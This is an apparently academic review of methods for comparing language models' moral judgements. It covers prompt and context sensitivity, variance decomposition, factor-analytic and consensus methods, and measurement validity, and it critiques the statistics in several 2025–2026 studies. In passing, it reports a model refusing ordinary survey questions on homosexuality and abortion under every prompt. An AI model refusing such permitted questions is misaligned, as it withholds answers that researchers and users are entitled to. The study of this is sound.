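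With a single prompt, $(MI)_{ij}$ and $(MIP)_{ijp}$ always occur as a sum, and no number of repetitions can separate them. Repetition only averages out $\epsilon$. With $q$ prompts and $r$ repetitions, an analysis of variance can estimate the model-by-item variance from two mean squares:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{MI} = \frac{M_{MI} - M_{MIP}}{qr}.$$

For $m$ models, $n$ items and $q$ prompts, the second mean square has $(m-1)(n-1)(q-1)$ degrees of freedom. With one prompt, this is zero, so there is no estimate to subtract.

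The decomposition also shows which comparison makes the fairest test. Subtract each rating vector's own mean, and assume that the parts are unrelated. The expected squared difference between two ratings of the same item is then:

| Comparison | Expected squared difference |
|---|---|
| One model, two prompts | $2(\sigma^2_{IP} + \sigma^2_{MIP} + \sigma^2_\epsilon)$ |
| Two models, one prompt | $2(\sigma^2_{MI} + \sigma^2_{MIP} + \sigma^2_\epsilon)$ |
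| Two models, two prompts | $2(\sigma^2_{MI} + \sigma^2_{IP} + \sigma^2_{MIP} + \sigma^2_\epsilon)$ |

The top and bottom rows differ by exactly $2\sigma^2_{MI}$, so comparing them tests for a difference between models. In practice, that means checking whether model A under one prompt is further from model B under a second prompt than from itself under that second prompt. The more obvious comparison, between the top two rows, can mislead because a new wording may move every model's ratings in the same way. Each model would then differ a lot from itself, but this wouldn't be evidence against a difference between models.

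Psychologists have begun to use decompositions of this kind for language models. The University of Marburg's *Neue Publikation zur Evaluierung von Large Language Models* (2026) presents a template by Angelike and Heck that includes such a decomposition, with a case study on how the choice of model, answer format and examples in the prompt affects ratings of emotional tone.

### A gap that moves from one dilemma to another

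*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) tested four older OpenAI models on two dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. The sacrifice means pulling a lever to divert a runaway trolley in the trolley case, and pushing someone off a bridge in the footbridge case. Himmelreich asked each question in four versions, 100 times per model. The figures give the share of replies that endorse the sacrifice for two of the models and two of the versions, which are enough to show the problem.

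| Dilemma and question | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trolley, "Should I…?" | 14% | 100% |
| Trolley, "Is it morally permissible…?" | 99% | 100% |
| Footbridge, "Should I…?" | 0% | 7% |
| Footbridge, "Is it morally permissible…?" | 0% | 92% |

The two models look far apart on the trolley case and close on the footbridge case when the question begins with "Should I…?", but the pattern reverses when it begins with "Is it morally permissible…?" This is a model-by-item-by-prompt effect. Either wording alone would have suggested a clear but different conclusion about how the models differ.

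Part of the explanation has little to do with morality. On the original trolley question, 69% of GPT-4o's replies gave no clear answer, so the gap there comes mostly from non-answers. GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" even when a trolley prompt swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no", which makes its other "yes" answers hard to trust. The two questions also aren't quite equivalent, although Himmelreich treats them as ways of measuring the same disposition. An act can be permissible without being what someone should do, so a model could consistently answer that the push is permissible and still answer that one shouldn't do it.

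### Five writing contexts

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, varied the task a model was doing when it made a choice and kept the options the same. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model chose either with no task (the neutral context) or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. One line before the options named the task, and one line after them instructed the model to carry it out and choose. The models could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before choosing. The researchers presented each pair of options in both orders and collected over 1.2 million choices.

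About half of the choices were between 15 countries. Four questions were subjective, such as which country has "better vibes", and two were factual, about democracy and life expectancy. For each model and question, the researchers compared every pair of contexts, making 300 comparisons in all. The choices differed significantly in 37% of the comparisons (40% for the subjective questions and 31% for the factual ones). Compared with its own average, every model favoured countries in the Global South more when writing a vlog, and countries in the Global North more in the neutral context. A shift that all models share is an item-by-prompt effect, which changes every model's ranking but doesn't necessarily make the models less alike.

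Trhlik and colleagues repeated the country experiment on Llama-3.3-70B with paraphrased prompts to check that the context mattered more than the exact words. The paraphrase changed the choices significantly in 3 of 30 comparisons, while a change of context did so in 22 of 60. Country rankings correlated at 0.985 on average between the two wordings and 0.924 between contexts. Changing the temperature also had little effect. But these controls cover one model and one fairly minor paraphrase (e.g. "composing" a Reddit post instead of "writing" one), so they don't show that paraphrasing generally has little effect.

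The other half of the study used fitted utilities for 50 outcomes, such as saving a life in a given region, receiving money, and nuclear war. Across all 50, a model's rankings in two different contexts had an average Spearman correlation of 0.96. The correlation is high because hardly any context puts nuclear war above a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and different models agree on easy items for the same reason. Rankings within single domains were less stable. The correlations below are averages over the ten pairs of contexts, with the lowest pair in brackets.

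| Model | Outcomes that changed rank significantly | Correlation, human life | Correlation, money | Median shift in exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 0.80 (0.68) | 0.96 (0.91) | 1.69 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 60% | 0.85 (0.59) | 0.99 (0.99) | 2.15 times |
| Qwen3-30B | 70% | 0.80 (0.42) | 0.99 (0.96) | 2.33 times |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 0.95 (0.87) | 0.93 (0.82) | 2.49 times |
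| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 0.98 (0.96) | 0.84 (0.60) | 3.68 times |

Models differ in which domain is unstable. Claude's ranking of human lives hardly changed, but its ranking of sums of money did, mainly because it rated debts more favourably when writing for Reddit. Qwen's ranking of lives changed more than its ranking of money.

Low correlations within a domain can make differences in ranking look larger than they are. The 14 human-life outcomes are one death averted or one healthy year added in each of seven regions, which are similar enough that small changes in utility can reorder them. Mistral's lowest correlation for self-preservation was 0.40, but that domain has only four outcomes, and moving one of them two places is enough to lower the correlation that far.

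The last column concerns exchange rates. An exchange rate is the ratio of two utilities, such as the amount of money a model values as much as saving one life. Trhlik and colleagues calculated each ratio in all five contexts, ignoring its sign, and divided the largest value by the smallest. The median result, averaged over the five models, is 2.47. For money against human life it is 1.89, so the price a model implicitly puts on a life can nearly double depending on the type of text it is writing.

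This measure overstates instability to some extent. It divides the largest of five noisy estimates by the smallest, so noise alone puts it above 1, and adding contexts can only raise it. The typical shift between two contexts was a factor of 1.55. Ratios also become erratic when a utility is close to zero, which is probably why the factor exceeds 38 for the most extreme 5% of pairs. Some reversals are easy to interpret without ratios, though. When writing a school essay, Claude ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing a death in six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the vlog context and for none in the other three contexts.

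Part of the effect seems to arise while the model reasons in the style of the task. When Qwen had to choose without reasoning, its median shift in exchange rates fell from 2.33 times to 1.36 times. (The paper's appendix compares 1.36 with 2.47, but 2.47 is the average across five models.) However, Llama-3.3-70B's choices between countries differed significantly in 41 of 60 comparisons without reasoning, up from 22 with it, partly because its choices were more consistent, which made small shifts easier to detect.

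These utility results cover only half of the within-versus-between test. They show how much each model's utilities change between contexts, but a correlation of 0.96 between contexts could be higher or lower than the correlation between two models in the same context. Trhlik and colleagues have released the choices and the fitted utilities, so anyone can calculate the correlations between models. The same test would be worth doing for the similarity in utilities that Mazeika and colleagues reported, because their robustness checks included translation, rephrasing and unrelated added text but no change of task.

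### Which changes flip a verdict

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked four models, all since superseded, to judge 2,939 Reddit dilemmas. The models chose between five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or there isn't enough information. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote the dilemmas in eleven ways. Some rewrites made a small edit, such as adding a remark about the weather. Others retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's language, and others added a sentence meant to sway the verdict. In a smaller sample, the researchers kept the stories unchanged and varied the procedure.

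| Change | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5-72B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small edit to the story | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| Persuasive sentence | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| New viewpoint | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% | 24.3% |
| Explanation before verdict | 21% | 13% | 27% | 30% | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 39% | 11% | 19% | 21% | 22.5% |
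| No instructions, free reply | 47% | 53% | 51% | 69% | 55% |

(The system prompt is a separate message that sets up the conversation before the user's question.)

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that small edits have no more effect than ordinary sampling, because the models' "self-disagreement" without any edit averaged 8.3%. That baseline is too high because it counts every dilemma on which any of three runs differed, while a flip means that one new reply differs from the majority of those three. Sampling alone would produce flips on roughly 3% to 5% of dilemmas, so small edits probably do change a few verdicts.

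Changing the viewpoint had a much larger effect, flipping 24.3% of verdicts. Two different models disagreed on an average of 29.2% of the original dilemmas, so retelling a story from another viewpoint changed the verdict nearly as often as asking a different model did. Yet the rewrites raised average agreement between models by only 0.6 percentage points, because many flips brought an outlying model into line with the rest. A researcher could replicate the average agreement with reworded dilemmas and still find that many individual verdicts had changed.

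Changing the procedure seems to matter about as much as changing the model, but not clearly more, although the researchers also describe procedure as the strongest influence of all. Three structured procedures (verdict first, explanation first, and instructions in the system prompt) gave matching verdicts 67.6% of the time, slightly less than the 70.8% for different models. But these figures come from different sets of dilemmas. The procedure sample gave equal weight to four types of verdict, while more than half the verdicts in the full set blamed the other party. That verdict is by far the most stable, with rewrites changing it 8.9% of the time, against 54.0% for "no one at fault". Agreement between models would presumably have been lower on the procedure sample too. Kappa was 0.55 between procedures, which is within the range of 0.32 to 0.62 between pairs of models.

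The 55% for free replies is less reliable because GPT-4.1-mini sorted those replies into the five verdicts. It agreed with two human raters on only 48% and 56% of the replies they checked, so some of the apparent flips must be sorting errors.

The table also shows that a model can be repeatable without being robust. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the four when the prompt stayed the same, but it changed the most verdicts when the same instructions were moved to the system prompt. By contrast, the models in Madur's study rarely changed a verdict between paraphrases. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) also found that five models' ratings of a whistleblowing doctor changed little when the prompts matched the stories and demographic profiles of two different human samples.

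### Language and answer format

Models' agreement with human moral judgements can vary with the language of the prompt. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open-weight models in six languages. One of its four sets of dilemmas has human judgements collected separately in each language, so no language has the advantage of being the original. The match between the models' verdicts and the human majority was measured by weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1. The score was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

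These scores measure agreement with people, so they don't show how often a model contradicts itself between languages. A model could score similarly in two languages while making quite different errors in each. The models also ranged from 2 to 70 billion parameters, and a small model may score low in Hindi because it doesn't understand the language well. Still, the drop is large enough that comparing one model tested in English with another tested in Hindi would be worthless. Even if all models are tested in English, the results only measure their agreement in English.

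Answer format can matter as much. In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) scored 20 older models in two ways on the same items, each pairing a topic with a country. One score came from the probabilities of moral and non-moral wordings, as in the earlier work on sentence templates. For the other, the model recalled the country's norms, reasoned briefly and gave a number between −1 and +1, and the researchers averaged five answers. They correlated both scores with two international surveys.

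The direct answers matched the surveys better for all 20 models. On the World Values Survey, the format hardly changed the models' ranking. The rankings under the two formats have a Spearman correlation of 0.97, calculated from the published figures. On the Pew survey, which has fewer topics and countries, the correlation is only 0.33. With direct answers, Qwen-2.5-7B rose there from 19th to 4th and Llama-3.3-70B from 15th to 3rd, while Phi-3 fell from 4th to 13th. The two formats also differ in whether the model reasons first, so the reasoning, rather than the use of a number, may have changed the ranking.

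### When the answer ought to change

One could reply that a good judge should respond to context. Breaking a promise to meet a friend for lunch is worse if the friend has travelled for hours, so a model that judged both cases the same would be missing a morally relevant detail.

Models can adjust their ratings too little when a scenario's meaning changes. Researchers gave 30 short scenarios to 374 people in the United States and to four older models, along with versions in which a few changed words altered the meaning. In one scenario, someone campaigns to release wrongfully convicted prisoners, and in the reworded version the prisoners are rightfully convicted. On a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), people's average rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's fell from 3.86 to 3.81. Over all 30 scenarios, people's ratings changed by 2.20 points on average,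 GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42, and the other three models' by 0.75 to 1.25.

The rewording also exposed differences between the models, whose ratings correlated with each other at 0.98 or higher on the original scenarios but at only 0.71 to 0.92 on the reworded ones. The originals had already appeared in published research, so the models may have learned the usual judgement of them. Some of the new versions are a harsh test because they are odd (in one, a person rescues a tree from an injured kitten), though the instructions did include a warning that strange wording was not a mistake.

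Self-agreement is only desirable when two versions of a prompt pose the same moral question, since a model that ignored its prompt would agree with itself perfectly. A rewrite that changes the facts is a new item, and one that changes "should" to "permissible" measures something else. People who haven't seen the models' answers can judge which rewrites are equivalent, though it is better to have them rate both versions themselves. In the Reddit study, two reviewers checked 100 rewrites and agreed that all of them preserved the central conflict. But Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that a new viewpoint can change how deliberate an act seems. If human readers also shifted their blame after reading the third-person version, part of the 24.3% would be reasonable.

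The writing contexts are harder to classify, because a model that picks one option for a Reddit post may be predicting what such a post would argue. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the contexts changed the models' preferences or their guesses about what the user expects. Writing for an audience is a legitimate skill, but the contexts also shifted answers to factual questions, and life expectancy in Peru doesn't depend on whether someone is making a vlog. It is also hard to see why the type of text should affect the monetary value of a life. The reply is a good reason to choose prompts carefully, but it doesn't justify using only one.

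### A crossed design

In a crossed design, every model judges every item under every prompt. Researchers should fix the set of prompts before seeing any results, and should vary the wording, the answer format and where the instructions appear. If the models will work in several languages or kinds of task, the set should include those too. Ten models, 100 contested items and five prompts in both option orders come to 10,000 replies, which is affordable. Researchers should also mix the prompts and models throughout the collection period, because hosted models can change within days. In Himmelreich's data, GPT-4o's share of "yes" answers to the same trolley prompt fell from 30% to 14% in nine days.

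Using several prompts is also a better use of a fixed budget than repeating one. The share of a model's distinctive ratings that would hold up under new prompts is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{MI}}{\sigma^2_{MI} + \sigma^2_{MIP}/q + \sigma^2_\epsilon/(qr)}.$$

Suppose the model-by-item and three-way variances are both 4 and the noise variance is 1. Repeating one prompt five times gives a model-by-item share of $4/(4 + 4 + 0.2) = 0.49$. Using five prompts once each takes the same number of replies and raises the share to $4/(4 + 0.8 + 0.2) = 0.80$.

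A study should report how similar each pair of models is under each prompt, how similar their ratings are when pooled over prompts, and how similar each model's own ratings are from one prompt to another. It should count refusals separately for each prompt, since the wording can trigger them. If the formats use different scales, it should standardise the ratings before pooling them.

The pooled figure suits general claims about two models, but someone who will always use the same prompt should look at the result for that prompt, which includes the three-way effect. In the unstable case, the pooled figure alone would make A and B look identical, even though they differ by 4 points on two of the six acts whichever question a user asks.

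## What pairwise comparison misses

A crossed design gives a similarity score for every pair of models, or 190 scores for 20 models. Readers cannot tell from these scores which items produced them, whether a group of similar models shares one set of views, or whether items that group together in people's judgements also do so in models' judgements.

Mohammadi and colleagues published a table of this kind for some twenty models, all old by now, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4o. Each model had a score for every combination of country and topic. They took 55 countries and 19 topics from the World Values Survey, which asks people how justifiable they find acts such as divorce or cheating on taxes, and 39 countries and eight topics from a Pew survey. For each survey, they correlated the scores of every pair of models across all the combinations and showed the results in a coloured grid. On the World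 Values Survey, the three sizes of GPT-2 resembled each other, while two Qwen models correlated weakly or negatively with Gemma-9 and Falcon-40.

They then built a tree by repeatedly merging the closest models, with $1 - r$ as the distance. This procedure produces a tree from any numbers, including random ones, and here the tree depended on the survey. On the Pew topics, GPT-2 was close to Gemma-9, a much later model from a different developer. The grid and the tree also include GPT-4o, although its stated ratings aren't directly comparable with scores from word probabilities.

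A single correlation over 1,045 combinations of topic and country doesn't separate agreement about topics from agreement about countries. Two models that both score theft below divorce everywhere will have correlated scores even if they disagree about every difference between countries. To separate the two, one can average each model's scores over countries and correlate the 19 topic averages, then subtract those averages from the scores and correlate what remains. Mohammadi and colleagues list the topics on which models differed most from the surveys, led by political violence and suicide. But two models can differ from a survey by the same amount in opposite directions, so the list doesn't show where models disagree with each other.

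Pearson's $r$ is a sum with one term per item, so for a small table one can see how much each item contributes. In the invented ratings, torture and charity each contribute 0.31 to the 0.80 between A and B, robbery 0.20, the small promise 0.05, and the white lie and eating meat −0.04 each. The two acts that A and B disagree about hardly affect the total, because each model rates them close to its own average.

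### A shared core or overlapping pairs

Suppose three models each condemn 20 of 100 contested acts, and any two of them both condemn 10 of the same acts. Kappa is 0.38 for every pair, but two very different patterns of condemnation are consistent with these numbers.

| Pattern | Acts all three condemn | Acts exactly two condemn | Acts only one condemns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared core | 10 | 0 | 30 |
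| Overlapping pairs | 0 | 30 | 0 |

The pairwise table is the same in both cases, but someone who rules out an act only when all three models condemn it would rule out ten acts in the first case and none in the second.

High similarity in a larger group does put a limit on this. Think of each model's ratings as a sum of unrelated components, some of which it has in common with other models. If no component is common to more than $g$ of the $k$ models, their average correlation can't exceed

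$$\bar{r} \leq \frac{g - 1}{k - 1}.$$

If models overlap only in pairs, their average correlation can be at most 0.5 for three models and 0.11 for ten, because each of the ten has to divide its ratings among the nine others. An average correlation of 0.6 among ten models therefore requires at least one component shared by seven or more of them. The formula doesn't identify that component, but on raw ratings it will usually be the shared profile.

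### Factor analysis by rater

Q methodology, which the psychologist William Stephenson developed from the 1930s onwards, groups people who order questions alike, whereas ordinary factor analysis groups questions that people answer alike. To apply it to models, the researcher starts from the usual table of pairwise correlations and finds the weighted average of the rating vectors that accounts for as much of their variation as possible. Each model's correlation with this first component is called its loading. The next component accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. The researcher then usually rotates the components so that each model loads mainly on one, and averages the ratings of the models that load on the same component. The result, called a factor array, is a typical rating vector for the viewpoint those models share.

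In the invented table, the first component accounts for 91% of the variation, with loadings of 0.98 for A and C and 0.90 for B. The second accounts for the other 9% and separates B from A and C, with eating meat at one end and the white lie at the other. The method therefore identifies both which model differs and which acts account for the difference. But the 91% comes mostly from torture, robbery and charity, so a dominant first component is no better evidence of shared moral views than a high average correlation.

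### Twelve models sort 140 statements

Zheng and colleagues had people and models sort 140 moral statements into nine columns, in the most thorough use of Q methodology on language models. They wrote the statements to cover Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, but the coverage is uneven, with 42 statements on justice and the welfare of all people and none on humility. They recruited 35 participants from 22 countries through their personal networks, and 31 of the participants were under 35. The twelve models came from four families (GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen). Each model sorted the statements ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at 0.7, for a total of 240 sorts.

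Factor analysis of the human sorts gave three viewpoints, which the researchers named Empathic Protection (22 people), Civic Decency (8) and Liberty & Accountability (5). Repeating the analysis with one person left out each time hardly changed the viewpoints (average correlations with the originals were 0.997, 0.981 and 0.950), though this is a mild test. Oddly, Empathic Protection's bottom column, labelled "extremely unacceptable", includes the statements that a society tolerating hunger is failing morally and that protecting civil liberties is a core moral task. Nearly all 140 statements are agreeable, so the fixed columns force people to put some acceptable principles at the bottom, but the names still don't describe the viewpoints very well.

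To compare models with people, Zheng and colleagues gave every statement a position in three dimensions. For people, the three coordinates are the statement's scores in the three factor arrays. For a model, they come from a principal component analysis of its ten rankings. Two measures then compare the resulting arrangements:

- Procrustes similarity rotates or reflects the human arrangement until it lies as close as possible to the model's, then correlates the coordinates. If $H$ and $M$ are the tables of human and model coordinates, the rotation $R$ minimises $\lVert HR - M \rVert$.
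- The distance-matrix comparison, which neuroscientists call representational similarity analysis, needs no rotation. It calculates the distance between every two statements in each arrangement, 9,730 distances in all, and takes the Spearman correlation between the two lists.

These are the results at temperature 0. Stability is the average correlation between a model's own repeated sorts.

| Model | Stability | Procrustes similarity to people | Distance-matrix correlation with people |
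|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.473 | 0.372 | 0.105 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.546 | 0.277 | 0.032 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.599 | 0.371 | 0.176 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.728 | 0.186 | 0.029 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.759 | 0.047 | −0.012 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.794 | 0.174 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.803 | 0.237 | 0.122 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.863 | 0.139 | −0.040 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.997 | 0.065 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.000 | undefined | undefined |
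| Qwen3-32B | 1.000 | undefined | undefined |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.000 | undefined | undefined |

The last three models gave such uniform rankings that the rankings vary in fewer than three dimensions, which leaves no three-dimensional arrangement to compare. The two Qwen models among them were just as uniform at temperature 0.7. A model that copied the list in the order given would also be perfectly stable, and it would pass the study's validity checks, which test only that each statement appears exactly once. Zheng and colleagues rightly treat the undefined scores as neither high nor low.

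The undefined cases point to a wider problem with the measure. A model that reproduced one person's ranking exactly in every run would have no score, because a model's arrangement depends on how its rankings differ between runs. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average ranking first. If the researchers followed that convention, they compared the priorities of different groups of people with one model's run-to-run noise. The results are consistent with this. Among the nine models with defined scores, stability and Procrustes similarity correlate at −0.82, so less stable models tend to score as more similar to humans. Zheng and colleagues interpret the same pattern as evidence that reliability and alignment are distinct properties.

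The same paper also reports a simpler comparison that is easier to interpret. It correlates each model's average ranking with each of the three human viewpoints and takes the highest of the three correlations. Over the 24 combinations of model and temperature, the median was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33. These are far below the correlations above 0.9 that models reach on easy acts, probably because almost everybody would put only a few of the 140 statements at the bottom.

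Prompt wording mattered more than run-to-run noise. GPT-5.1's average rankings under two phrasings correlated at only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7. Each average came from three runs, and given how stable GPT-5.1 was between runs, noise alone would have reduced the correlation only to about 0.74. Using the nine columns instead of the full ranking made little difference.

The study compares each model with people but not with the other models, so it doesn't show whether the twelve models share a viewpoint. Averaging each model's rankings and including the twelve averages in the same factor analysis as the 35 human sorts could show this. If all the models loaded on one factor that few people loaded on, they would share a viewpoint that few of the people held.

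### One answer key

Cultural consensus theory goes a step further and treats a dominant factor as evidence of a single set of answers behind the agreement. Romney, Weller and Batchelder proposed it in 1986 for anthropologists who don't know the "right" answers to questions about a culture, such as which illnesses its members consider contagious. The theory assumes that there is one answer key, that each person $i$ knows any given answer with probability $D_i$ and otherwise guesses, and that people's answers are independent apart from the key. If $M_{ij}$ is the share of yes-or-no questions on which $i$ and $j$ match, then on average

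$$2M_{ij} - 1 = D_i D_j.$$

The left-hand side is PABAK, the adjusted agreement from the discussion of kappa. A factor analysis of these values estimates each person's $D$, which the theory calls competence. More competent people's answers then get more weight in reconstructing the key. By a common rule of thumb, a single key is plausible if the first factor accounts for at least three times as much variation as the second.

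The verdicts from the invented table, cut above 5, don't fit. The adjusted agreement is 0.33 for A and B, 0.67 for A and C, and zero for B and C. For B and C to have zero adjusted agreement, one of them must have zero competence, but then its adjusted agreement with A would also be zero.

The independence assumption fails for related models. Suppose four models each have a true competence of 0.5. Three belong to one family and, on a random half of the questions, all give the same answer, right or wrong. The adjusted agreement is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.625$ within the family and 0.25 between any of its members and the outsider. A single factor fits these numbers perfectly, with an estimated competence of 0.79 for each family member and 0.32 for the outsider. The analysis would therefore report one answer key and give each family member more than three times the outsider's weight, even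 though all four models are equally competent.

The grouping of the GPT-2 models suggests this is a practical concern. Averaging each family's ratings first, or keeping one model per family, reduces the problem, although models from different developers may also share training data. Even if the raters were independent, the key would show only what they agree on, and they could be wrong.

### Networks of similar models

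A similarity table can be based on correlation, or on whether several models' choices could all come from one set of preferences, which Seror (2025) examined in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*. In October 2024, he asked 39 models, all since superseded, to rate five claims from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One claim was that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings, and another was that it is acceptable to restrict autonomy for the good of society.

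After one unconstrained round, every model went through 160 rounds in which it picked one of 100 sets of five answers. All the sets in a round satisfied the same constraint, like a shopper's budget. In one round, the five answers had to add up to 12, with the first counting double, so agreeing more with one claim meant agreeing less with another. The claim that counted double varied between rounds, as did the claims for which the budget limited disagreement instead of agreement.

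Economists test such choices with the generalised axiom of revealed preference. Roughly, if a model picks x when y is within the budget, and y when z is, it shouldn't pick z when x would have cost less. Choices satisfy the axiom exactly when some utility function could explain them. Seror scored how nearly each model's choices satisfied it and compared the score with those of 1,000 sets of random choices from the same options. Seven of the 39 models scored higher than at least 95% of the random sets. About two would do so by chance, so some of the seven are probably consistent, but one or two may have scored that high by chance.

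Seror also fitted a utility function to each of the seven models. Their ideal answers were mostly close to 2.5, the middle of the scale, which he interprets as neutrality. Llama 3.2 1B answered 0 to every claim in the free round, yet its fitted ideals lay between 2.2 and 2.8. Seror suggests the model may be censoring itself, but choices made nearly at random would also average roughly between 2 and 3, because every budget keeps the answers an average of about 2 points from one end of the scale or the other.

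To compare the seven, he built 500 mixed datasets with 20 choices from each model. In each dataset, a program found the largest group of models whose combined choices were consistent enough to come from one set of preferences, set that group aside, and repeated the search among the rest. The similarity of two models is the share of datasets in which they landed in the same group. It ranged from 24% for GPT-4 and Llama 3.2 1B to 48% for the closest models, which include Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen1.5-110B, with an average of about 30%. (The paper also gives a standard deviation of 14 points, which is too large for figures within that range.)

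Drawing a link between models above a chosen similarity turns the table into a network:

| Similarity needed for a link | Resulting network |
|---|---|
| 25% | Six models all linked to each other, Llama 3.2 1B isolated |
| 30% | Five models all linked to each other, Llama 3 70B with two links, Llama 3.2 1B isolated |
| 35% | Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini and Qwen linked to each other, Mixtral linked only to Claude, GPT-4 only to Gemini, both Llamas isolated |

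Seror concludes that the models share a core, and writes that at the 25% level the six linked models fall into the same group in at least a quarter of the datasets. This doesn't follow, because each link shows only how often two models were grouped together. If every dataset had split the six models at random into two groups of three, each pair would have been together 40% of the time, but all six would never have been together. Counting the datasets in which all six were grouped together would test the claim directly.

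The percentages also need a baseline, because random choices would sometimes pass the consistency requirement together too. The requirement was lenient, set at the score of the least consistent of the seven models (0.33, where 1 is perfect). Seror points out that two models can also land in the same group with quite different answers, provided that one set of preferences could explain both. His similarity measure therefore reflects compatibility, and a high value doesn't mean that two models would give a user the same advice.

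### Whether the items hang together

Many comparisons add up items into scales, such as a score for loyalty or authority. This assumes that the items measure the same thing in everyone who answers them. A standard model for the answer of respondent $j$ to item $i$ is

$$x_{ij} = \nu_i + \lambda_i \eta_j + \epsilon_{ij},$$

where $\eta_j$ is the respondent's level of the trait, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the item reflects it, $\nu_i$ is the item's own level and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is noise. Measurement invariance means that these item properties are the same in different groups. If $\lambda_i$ is the same for people and models, a one-point difference in the trait has the same meaning in both. Comparing their averages requires the same $\nu_i$ too. Otherwise a model could get a higher authority score than people simply because it reads one item differently.

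Coppolillo and Ferrara (2026), in *MOSAIC*, report signs that invariance fails. They gave three models (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B) 642 items five times each, drawn from nine questionnaires and four sets of dilemmas from online games. They compared the correlations between scales with those in published studies of people. Most of the human correlations were missing or reversed in the models. People who value tradition tend to value loyalty, but in the models this correlation was strongly negative. Egalitarianism on one questionnaire correlated negatively with equality on another, though both should measure the same principle. Support for social dominance correlated positively with caring, the opposite of the human pattern.

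These reversals are weaker evidence than they look, because three models are far too few to estimate a correlation. If three models' scores on two scales are unrelated and normally distributed, the correlation will be beyond ±0.71 half the time. The many significant results suggest that the researchers treated all 15 runs as separate observations. Each model's five runs gave nearly the same scores, so the repeated runs add little independent evidence, although Coppolillo and Ferrara argue that this consistency rules out noise as an explanation for the reversals. With 15 independent observations, a correlation is significant at the 5% level if it is beyond about ±0.51. If three models gave identical scores on every run, two unrelated scales would pass that threshold about two times in three.

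Some of the results could also have a simpler explanation, which is that the models tend to agree with statements. All three scored high on scales that ought to conflict, including near the maximum for rewarding merit over equality.

The dilemmas let us check a preference within a single model, so this evidence doesn't depend on the number of models. Qwen showed no preference between saving men and women from a self-driving car, favoured women and girls as recipients of a donation, and favoured male embryos in a game about IVF. Gemini chose to save more lives in the car dilemmas but not in the donation ones. Someone might have good reasons to treat these decisions differently, but a single score for "preference by sex" would average Qwen's opposite choices and make it look neutral.

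A proper test of invariance would fit the equation above jointly to people and to dozens of models from separate families. Without such a test, comparing models on individual items is safer than comparing them on scales designed for people.

### Ten answers, two coordinates

Cultural maps compress answers even further. The best known, by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, places countries on two axes, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) explains that the axes come from a factor analysis of national data. They reflect which answers go together across countries, and the same answers needn't go together across models.

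Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tried to place twelve models, most of them small or old, on such a map. Their ten questions cover happiness, trust, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, political priorities and the qualities children should learn. They derived two axes from the average answers of 88 countries and calculated each model's position with the same weights. Ten models got a position, all in the self-expression half.

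Reducing ten answers to two coordinates discards eight dimensions in which models can differ. If the questions on homosexuality and trust have equal weight on the same axis, two models can land on the same spot even though one finds homosexuality one standard deviation more acceptable and scores one standard deviation lower on trust. GPT-4o and Yi-6B, a small Chinese model, were the closest pair on the map, about 0.5 units apart, but their positions alone can't show whether they agree on any single question.

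The map is also a poor guide to moral judgement. Only two of the ten questions, on homosexuality and abortion, ask whether something is justifiable. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) lists them under different axes, so each is mixed with answers on other subjects. Llama 3.1 8B declined both questions under every prompt, so it has no position on the map, although it answered other questions.

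A model's position also depends on the prompt. Nguyen and Ahmad phrased the instructions in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone. Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.4 units, more than four times the distance between GPT-4o and Yi-6B, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1. They report that noise exceeded the spread between models for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question. That count is probably too high because they add the standard deviations from resampling and rewording. Independent sources of noise combine through their squares, so two standard deviations of 0.6 give a total of about 0.85, not 1.2.

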